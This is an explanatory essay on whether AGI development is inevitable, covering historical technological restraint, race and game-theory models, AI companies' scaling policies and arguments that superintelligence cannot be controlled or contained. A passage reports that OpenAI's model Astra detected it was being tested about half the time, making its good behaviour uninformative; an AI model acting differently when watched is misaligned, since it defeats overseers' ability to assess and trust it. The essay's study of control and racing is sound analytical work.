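Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think a narrower ban would be enough. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they propose banning the development of more capable general systems while letting people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars and exempting supervised medical AI. This largely answers the complaint that relinquishment means abandoning the sick. It only partly answers Wood, because regulators would still have to decide how capable is too capable, and would probably have to set the limit well below the level that is actually dangerous.

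### Changing the order of inventions

By 2003, Bostrom could list several replies to Joy in *The Transhumanist FAQ*. Some came from More. Bostrom also included the arguments that the poorest people may accept more risk for a technology that could improve their lives, and that a ban would delay protective uses of the banned technology.

The FAQ instead recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying ways to turn germs into weapons. For military technologies that nobody could verifiably ban, the FAQ favoured faster development in responsible countries than in potential enemies. It also noted that bans that are unenforceable today may become enforceable as surveillance technology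 and international relations change.

Joy had doubted that defences could keep up. Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a test case. They copy themselves and many people write them, yet he estimated their damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. But defenders can learn from each computer virus attack, and they might not get a second chance against a superintelligence or an engineered plague.

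Anyone who recommends differential development must believe that people have some control over technology. If people can delay a harmful invention long enough to prepare for it, they can change the order of inventions, even if they can't change which ones are eventually made. Using the method also requires knowing which technologies are protective. The FAQ included superintelligence and information technology in general, and described the case for pursuing both vigorously as strong. Eleven years later, the same principle led to nearly opposite advice about computers. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged that faster hardware was probably bad, at least on the impersonal view, which counts all the lives that might result from a choice. *Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on the book, gives his reasons. Cheap computing power brings machine intelligence sooner, lets people build it by brute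 force with less understanding, and gives small and careless projects a better chance.

### How strong is the claim?

The argument that AGI is inevitable has four premises:

1. AGI is possible, and people can work out how to build it.
2. The rewards for building it are enormous.
3. Many companies and governments are able to try.
4. No authority can stop all of them.

Writers who accept that somebody will build AGI can mean very different things. Bostrom's 2003 claim was modest. He said that somebody would probably build superintelligence sooner or later, which sets no deadline and leaves open the possibility that nobody will.

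In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which he later revisited in *Superintelligence*. It holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The reasoning is that as knowledge and tools improve across the board, even a project that nobody wants to fund becomes easier each decade, until a tiny effort is enough to complete it.

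Bostrom presented this as a conjecture, not a law. It would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people never developed one although research continued. A lasting ban on AGI while other science continued would be an example of the second case, so using the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail is circular. Bostrom also pointed out that having a capability does not mean using it.

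The boldest version of the inevitability claim comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate every job. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way. They expect that, whatever anyone chooses, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", including AI agents that replace human workers entirely.

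Their best evidence is how often people invent the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The essay also describes how the Aztecs, separated from Europe for more than ten thousand years, had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials much as the Spanish did.

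These coincidences show that an inventor who abstains will not delay an invention for long, so a laboratory is unlikely to prevent AGI merely by declining to work on it. But Bell and Gray were both free to file, so their case is little evidence of what happens when governments forbid everyone to build something.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, wrote a reply called *Technocalvinism*, after the doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Incas loaded llamas but never hitched them to carts. Evidently, having the ingredients for a technology did not guarantee that people would develop it. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements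 about the history of technology. This dispute fits their description well, since both sides use the Aztecs to support their views.

Mexico had no wheeled carts until the Spanish brought them, which is good evidence that a useful invention can be missing for centuries. It is weaker evidence that people can renounce one, because nobody in Mexico seems to have decided against carts. If a country gives up AGI today, its competitors will notice.

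Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because Mechanize's founders can explain any missing technology by saying that it was never decisive or that its time has not yet come. This is a fair criticism of their opening claim, but they narrow it as the essay goes on. They allow that delay may be possible and that societies can do without a technology, such as nuclear power, that has good substitutes. They end up defending the claim that humanity cannot permanently forgo a technology that gives its users quick and overwhelming advantages, which someone campaigning for a twenty-year pause could accept.

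### Testing the premises

The safest premise is that AGI is possible. Human brains are physical objects that do the work an AGI would do, and AI systems now do so much of that work that the rest is unlikely to stay out of reach forever. But AGI could be possible without being controllable, and the size of the rewards depends on whether people can control it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that countless possible machines are never built because they would be worthless or worse. If a superintelligence would probably destroy the world as soon as its makers asked it to do something, she argues, nobody has an economic incentive to build that either. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that people who call the race unstoppable have not grasped that the winner dies too.

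As Grace concedes, developers may be wrong about the danger, or may accept it because they care more about a chance of scientific success. Joy gives the example of the Manhattan Project physicists, who began work on the atomic bomb for fear that Hitler would get one and continued after Germany surrendered, probably because the first test was so near. AI developers also earn money at each step, long before they build anything that could kill them. The second premise is therefore true of the steps toward AGI, but true of AGI itself only if its makers can control it or believe they can.

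Grace also thinks people overestimate the force of economic incentives. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Large rewards can evidently go uncollected for decades. But neither case involved a rival power that stood to gain an army from the result.

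The number of actors able to try to build AGI changes over time. Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough, and for AI he has so far been wrong. The most capable systems come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Drago adds that few people can do the leading research, and mentions a billion-dollar offer from Meta that a single researcher turned down. But computing gets cheaper and methods leak, so many others may later be able to train a system that only a giant company can train today. The third premise is therefore weak now but will probably become stronger.

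That leaves the claim that no authority can stop them all. Whether inspectors could enforce a ban depends on chips, data centres and treaties. Stopping AGI developers would not necessarily require a world government, though. Grace observes that people coordinate without one through stigma, professional norms, national laws, or a shared understanding that something is bad for them, as with eating sand. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the Mechanize founders treat humanity's present inability to act together as permanent. He argues that a civilisation with intentions could choose its own path through the possible technologies. He admits that humanity is not very coordinated at present, and nobody knows whether it could become so in time.

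### "Ever" and "soon"

An authority that wants to prevent AGI permanently has to succeed every year. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide ban has a 2 per cent chance of breaking down in any given year. The chance that it will have failed is about 18 per cent after ten years, 64 per cent after fifty and 87 per cent after a hundred. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes failure practically certain over a long enough time, and this is the sound part of the "sooner or later" argument.

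A ban may never fail if the yearly risk of a breakdown falls over time. If that risk starts at 2 per cent and halves every decade, because inspectors get better and people get used to the ban, the chance that the ban ever fails is only about a third. If cheaper computers make the risk rise, the ban will probably fail sooner. Whether AGI is inevitable in the long run therefore depends on whether enforcement improves faster than AGI gets easier to build, and nobody has a reliable way to forecast that.

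The argument is weakest when someone uses it to show that AGI must come soon. A ban that will probably fail within a century could still last for thirty years. Grace describes a habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited, and so concluding that if people can't stall AI for ever, they might as well not stall it at all. Thirty years may be what researchers need to make AGI safe, and much of the later discussion of pauses depends on how much they could do in that time.

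Many confident forecasts also leave out a condition. "Somebody will build AGI soon" is quite likely to be true if nobody acts to prevent it, but this does not mean that somebody will build it whatever anyone does. A doctor who says an infection will kill the patient is usually giving a reason to treat it. The arguments of More and the Mechanize founders depend on the unconditional forecast, which they support mostly with examples of failed bans.

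### What happened when people held back

Nuclear weapons are the favourite example on both sides. Scientists in Germany discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded a bomb in July 1945. During those years the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep their results out of the journals, but he wanted to slow down only Germany. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

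Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, recognised five nuclear states. Outside that group, only Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa are known to have built a bomb, and South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. This weakens the claim that no one turns down an overwhelming advantage, although some of the states that abandoned programmes were relying on an ally's nuclear weapons.

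The comparison with AGI is encouraging in one respect, because AI developers need advanced chips, which are hard to make, as are the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. But Joy was right that nuclear work is unusually easy to monitor, since tests and radioactivity reveal it and its civilian and military uses are reasonably separate. More importantly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb. Keeping the number of nuclear states near nine is a success because the world can survive nine. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to destroy the world, a ban has to prevent the first one from being built, and nuclear restraint did not prevent the first bomb.

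Governments did renounce one whole class of weapons, biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Joy's explanation for the American decision was that such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would have armed America's enemies. The same is true of a trained AI model, which anyone who steals the file can run. Joy called the renunciation a "shining example", but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted in 1992. The convention had no inspectors. The United States also gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons and its generals had little use for biological ones. Renouncing AGI would mean giving up far more, and cheating would be more tempting.

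Human cloning shows that restraint can last without a binding world treaty. In 1997, scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since outlawed human cloning, the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, and no birth of a human clone has been verified. Grace finds it notable that countries have held back from altering human reproduction without much explicit coordination, even though doing so might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample, but point out that it would take decades to bring any advantage, whereas AI brings one immediately. One rule-breaker could also do less with cloning than with AGI, since a secretly cloned child would cause a scandal but leave everyone else's lives unchanged.

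AI researchers most like to cite the Asilomar conference, because the scientists stopped themselves. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the experiments resume under safety rules graded by risk. They continued to rule out the most dangerous ones. The American government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

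The Asilomar pause worked. It lasted less than a year, and the researchers used the time to agree on conditions for resuming their work. It helped that the field was small and mostly publicly funded, and that the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Leading AI researchers are also few enough to know one another, but most of them work for companies whose value depends on continuing the research. They also lack a fairly good idea of how to contain what they are worried about, which the biologists had and needed to write their rules.

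Maas's longlist goes well beyond these famous cases. It contains about 160 possible instances of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, though many need further study. They include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed, and AI itself. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build machines that think, and an early commitment to other approaches may have held back neural networks for decades.

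Maas argues that cases of technological restraint are easy to miss. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but they mostly forget the ones that were never built, and later assume those would never have worked. It is also possible to count too many cases as restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars also had poor batteries. Dropping a technology because it is expensive or disappointing doesn't show that people could drop one that works. Maas thinks that worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few of his cases.

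Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they were far from completion, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public found them repellent. AI has fewer of these features or has them to a lesser degree. He calls restraint a backup strategy. His evidence refutes the idea that people never turn down a powerful technology, but Barnett and colleagues could still reply that none of his examples was as profitable as AI.

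### Can the belief make itself true?

What a developer does, if it is willing to stop only when others stop, depends on what it expects them to do. A company that is sure its rivals will build AGI has little reason to hold back, and when it carries on, it confirms its rivals' suspicions. They may all end up building something that each would have preferred nobody build. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* quotes the historians Hecht and Allen, who point out that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences.

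The claim that AGI is inevitable also affects who works on it. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. Drago thinks this shows that Mechanize's founders don't truly believe full automation is inevitable, because if they did, they would not need to recruit anyone, just as Marx would not have needed a manifesto. That is a little unfair, since the founders say they want to hasten the outcome, and people can consistently work to hasten something they think is bound to happen. But if talented people are as scarce as Drago says, each person the essay persuades makes its prediction more likely to come true.

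Belief in inevitability can also make people passive. When Joy first read Drexler in the 1980s, he found it calming to think nanotechnology was coming anyway, because he felt less pressure to solve so many problems in the present. Grace saw something similar among people worried about AI. By her account, they spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine. When that proved too hard and somebody suggested stopping the dangerous machines instead, they answered that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. So until about 2022, most of the people confident that nobody could slow AI down had never tried to do it. Grace wanted them to hold the two projects to the same standard of ambition.

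A change of expectations would help only with developers whose sole reason for building AGI is that they think someone else will. Others want what AGI could give them, as the early transhumanists did, and would keep building it even if every rival stopped.

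## If AGI is coming anyway, is building it carefully the best response?

Many people in the field have concluded that if somebody will build AGI whatever anyone else does, careful people should build it first and solve alignment as they go. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all worried about who would get to AGI first if they stayed out, and each new company added a competitor to the race.

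Their conclusion does not follow from inevitability alone. It also requires that:

- a careful builder can stay ahead of careless ones, or at least keep up with them, while being careful;
- being ahead makes the outcome safer, for example by giving the builder time for tests or influence over rivals and governments;
- the careful builder's presence does not speed up everyone else so much that it cancels the benefit.

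Whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining the race can depend on how its entry affects everyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent if a careless company builds AGI first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with a 30 per cent chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 40 to 31 per cent. But if its entry also leaves everyone with less time, so that the two risks rise to 50 and 20 per cent, the overall risk becomes 41 per cent, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out.

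### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow the team down. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the team's safety level, and if the AI doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster.

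A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a team can gain more by skimping on precautions than by being skilled at AI.

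Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

If two teams, with µ and enmity both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.9, either can raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent by cutting its safety by a percentage point. A win is worth 0.9 to that team, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by about 0.9 of a point. The extra danger lowers the payoff by only half a point, because it matters only in the half of cases where the team wins. Both teams therefore keep cutting. As safety falls, a win becomes worth less, and at a safety level of 0.5 the gain from a further cut no longer exceeds the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and both teams would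 have been better off staying at 0.9.

The paper's equations give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows about capabilities | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Friendlier teams are safer, as expected, but knowledge of the teams' capabilities surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take large risks, because skimping on safety is its best hope of winning. If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking even fewer. The strongest team's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams (up to a maximum of 1), so at an enmity of 1 a team with a lead of 0.3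 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

In this model, a lead lets the top team develop AI more safely, as the case for careful building requires. But the average lead shrinks as more teams compete. With µ at 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ (the importance of skill) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

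Every team in the model is equally willing to cut corners, so the model doesn't include the careful builder that the argument assumes. Extending the equations to include one gives a mixed result. Suppose that one team in the two-team race with a 50 per cent risk publicly commits itself to complete safety and keeps its word. The other team then needs to skimp less to win, so its best safety level is about 0.82, where 1 is complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 12 per cent. The committed team wins only a third of the time, but it still does better than it did in the original race.

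If a completely safe third team instead joins two that are already racing, it wins less than 4 per cent of the time. The others carry on much as before, and the risk stays at about 50 per cent. A third team that behaves like the other two raises the risk to 67 per cent. On these assumptions, a careful person would do far more good by changing how an existing competitor behaves than by starting a new one.

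The commitment also has to be firm, because once the rival has become safer, the committed team could improve its own prospects by secretly cutting its safety level to about 0.7.

The model is crude. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though some safety work also makes a product better, and it leaves out the possibility that the teams agree to stop.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Whether holding back is rational depends on what a competitor would gain by racing alone. In the tables below, A and B are two countries that could build superintelligence, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for A. B's position is the same with the names reversed.

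A prisoner's dilemma:

| Payoff to A | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 12 | 1 |

A trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt:

| Payoff to A | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma differs in only one number. A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B has the same incentive, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

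In the trust dilemma, or "stag hunt", A wants to race only if B does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each go after a hare if they doubt the others. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. With these payoffs, it is rational for A to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will too.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma. The payoffs in the second table are theirs. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons:

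- A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It would hold off only if it did not understand what was at stake, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related point that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.
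- The very fast improvement that a decisive advantage requires would leave developers very little time to work out how to control the AI.
- The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country as well as foreign ones. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

For these reasons, they think winning alone would be worth much less than mutual restraint. They add that inspections would not have to be perfect, because neither side would want to cheat unless it expected the other to.

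However, one of their own examples suggests that a good deal of confidence might be necessary. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To change its mind, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would hold back too. If it put its own risk of losing control at 50 per cent, it would need to be only a little more than 50 per cent confident.

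The more dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is, the less it has to trust its rival. Two governments can therefore also disagree about which game they are playing. A government that thinks AI will be easy to control sees a payoff of 12 where a more worried one sees 2, and the worried government can't count on it to hold back.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in *The New Indian Express*, describes a model of this type from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the two players may be unequal. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but not if its chip supply is reduced. If the model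 is right, convincing a rival of the danger may improve safety more than staying ahead in the race.

### The race to the top

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has made the fullest case for taking part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's approach as a middle way. He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that companies start to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top".

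The follow-up essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how this is supposed to work. He asks the many people who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The strategy therefore requires Anthropic to be successful enough for others to copy, but not strictly to win. He thinks it works better if Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

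The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes up that admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. This might be worthwhile if the safety practices at the top were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate. He also thinks a company can set an example from second place. Much of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Spreading good practice could prevent a catastrophe if competent engineering and moderate caution are enough. Otherwise, Anthropic is helping to bring the danger closer for the sake of improvements that won't prevent it.

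In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways in which Anthropic had added to the AI race, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and listed choices that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Both lists are evidence about Anthropic's motives, but the argument for building AGI carefully depends on how fast rivals would have moved if Anthropic had not existed, which neither list shows.

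Other critics object to the reasoning itself. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, accuses Anthropic of using the least cautious developers as its excuse for rushing ahead. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that nobody should take such a momentous step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Even a careful builder imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, and "someone else would have done it" is not usually a complete defence. This objection tends to be harder to see if AGI is assumed to be inevitable, because the builder then seems only to be reducing a risk that humanity faces anyway.

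### Did the safety promises hold?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause developing and releasing its models if they became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months, that some companies also added filters against biological weapons, and that the policies helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices.

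AI developers have been less willing to keep promises that might make them fall behind competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also no longer promises unilaterally to secure its models against theft by governments, and now recommends that level of security for the whole industry.

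Anthropic made the change partly because of competition, but also because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, and because governments had become less interested in regulation. It did not weaken its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the promise had never been as firm as many people thought, because a footnote allowed the company to relax its standards if a rival went ahead without similar ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

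Under the new policy, Anthropic's restraint depends partly on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no one else will soon have an AI able to automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such an AI has the risk under control, it will match their precautions. This is a sensible approach to a trust dilemma, but neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

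Some observers expect close races. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) interprets the company's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then "burning" its lead by spending the time on alignment research. CA23 credits Anthropic with improving some competitors' safety practices but expects its lead to be less than a month. That is very little time for a research problem that people have worked on for more than twenty years.

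OpenAI made its safety rules depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic's 2026 revision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

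OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The company used the pause to work on security and run more tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

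So companies can tolerate some delay, but Rodriguez argues that the same delay will set them back further in the future. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If its rivals' AI systems were doing all the research, they might make several months' progress in that time, and the gap would keep growing. A careful builder that paused would then lose its lead fastest during recursive self-improvement, when it would most need the extra time.

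Broken promises also make the next agreement harder to reach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's promises. In a trust dilemma, each side holds back only if it believes the other will, so this loss of credibility hurts even people who think the new policy is more realistic than the old one.

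### Should careful developers quit?

Some critics want careful companies to stop now, whatever their rivals do, and want their employees to resign. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His posts drew more than 100 million views.

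The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes having everyone who cares about alignment quit the AI companies. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the companies that build superintelligence caring about alignment. He thinks that chance is smaller if everyone who cares has left. Mowshowitz counters that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that people who quit and raise the alarm do make a difference.

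Alexander's argument supports staying in the race better than it supports joining. An established company has already drawn rivals into the race, and closing it would not undo that. Its researchers and chips might go to those rivals. A new company would add to the pressure on everyone, and in the extended race model even a completely safe newcomer does almost no good. Staying still does some harm, because each new model that a careful company releases gives the others something to catch up with. That harm is justified only if the company has a reasonable chance of aligning a superintelligence in the time that competition allows.

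## Can alignment be solved in time?

People who doubt that anyone will align a superintelligence in time have different reasons, which call for different responses. Some think alignment is impossible. If they are right, a pause would only postpone the disaster, and people would have to give up superintelligence for good. Others think researchers could solve alignment eventually, but not before somebody builds AGI. In that case, a long enough pause might be enough. Still others think developers could do it in time if they worked more carefully or more slowly than they do now. If the problem is carelessness, better practices might be enough.

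### Is alignment impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that people can't fully control advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car under "explicit" control brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it pulls over where safe. An "aligned" car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, the car doesn't wait for orders and might drive to the gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise. The passenger loses control as the car does more for the passenger's good, and Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement provides both complete safety and complete control.

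Yampolskiy adds a paradox in which a perfectly obedient AI is ordered to disobey and breaks the order whatever it does. So no machine can follow every order a person can put into words, but one that failed only on such orders would satisfy almost everyone. The trade-off between safety and obedience is more serious, but most people would accept a car that, when told to stop, pulls onto the hard shoulder first. Yampolskiy also complains that nobody has published a rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, and that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before they commit resources to it. That is a fair reason for doubt, but the question remains open because nobody has proved it either way.

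Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offered an actual proof, which a journal published in 2021. It builds on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
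2. Take any program, P, and suppose you want to know whether it ever finishes.
3. Write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program reaches its harmful step only if P finishes, so it is harmful if P finishes and harmless if P runs for ever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore tell you whether P finishes. No procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

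Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as input. They conclude that nobody could build a control that stops it exactly when its actions would be harmful.

The proof about harm checkers is sound, but it concerns a procedure that has to work for every program. Designers only need to check the program they build, and they can choose one that they are able to check. For example, a program that counts to ten will clearly finish, although no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish. A checker could also reject any program it can't prove harmless. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one.

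One of the paper's own examples supports this reply. As evidence of how hard such questions are, it mentions about 40 very small programs that nobody had managed to prove would run for ever. In 2024 a group of volunteers settled all of these cases, and a computer checked their proof. The general problem is still undecidable, but people answered it for the programs they cared about.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or poverty. However, engineers can prove some things about general systems too. They have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, isolates the programs running on it from one another, whatever those programs do, provided that the hardware works. The obstacle with AI is that nobody knows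 how to define "harms people" precisely enough to prove anything about it, or how to prove much about the behaviour of a network with many billions of trained numbers. This may remain true for a long time, but Turing's theorem does not imply that it always will.

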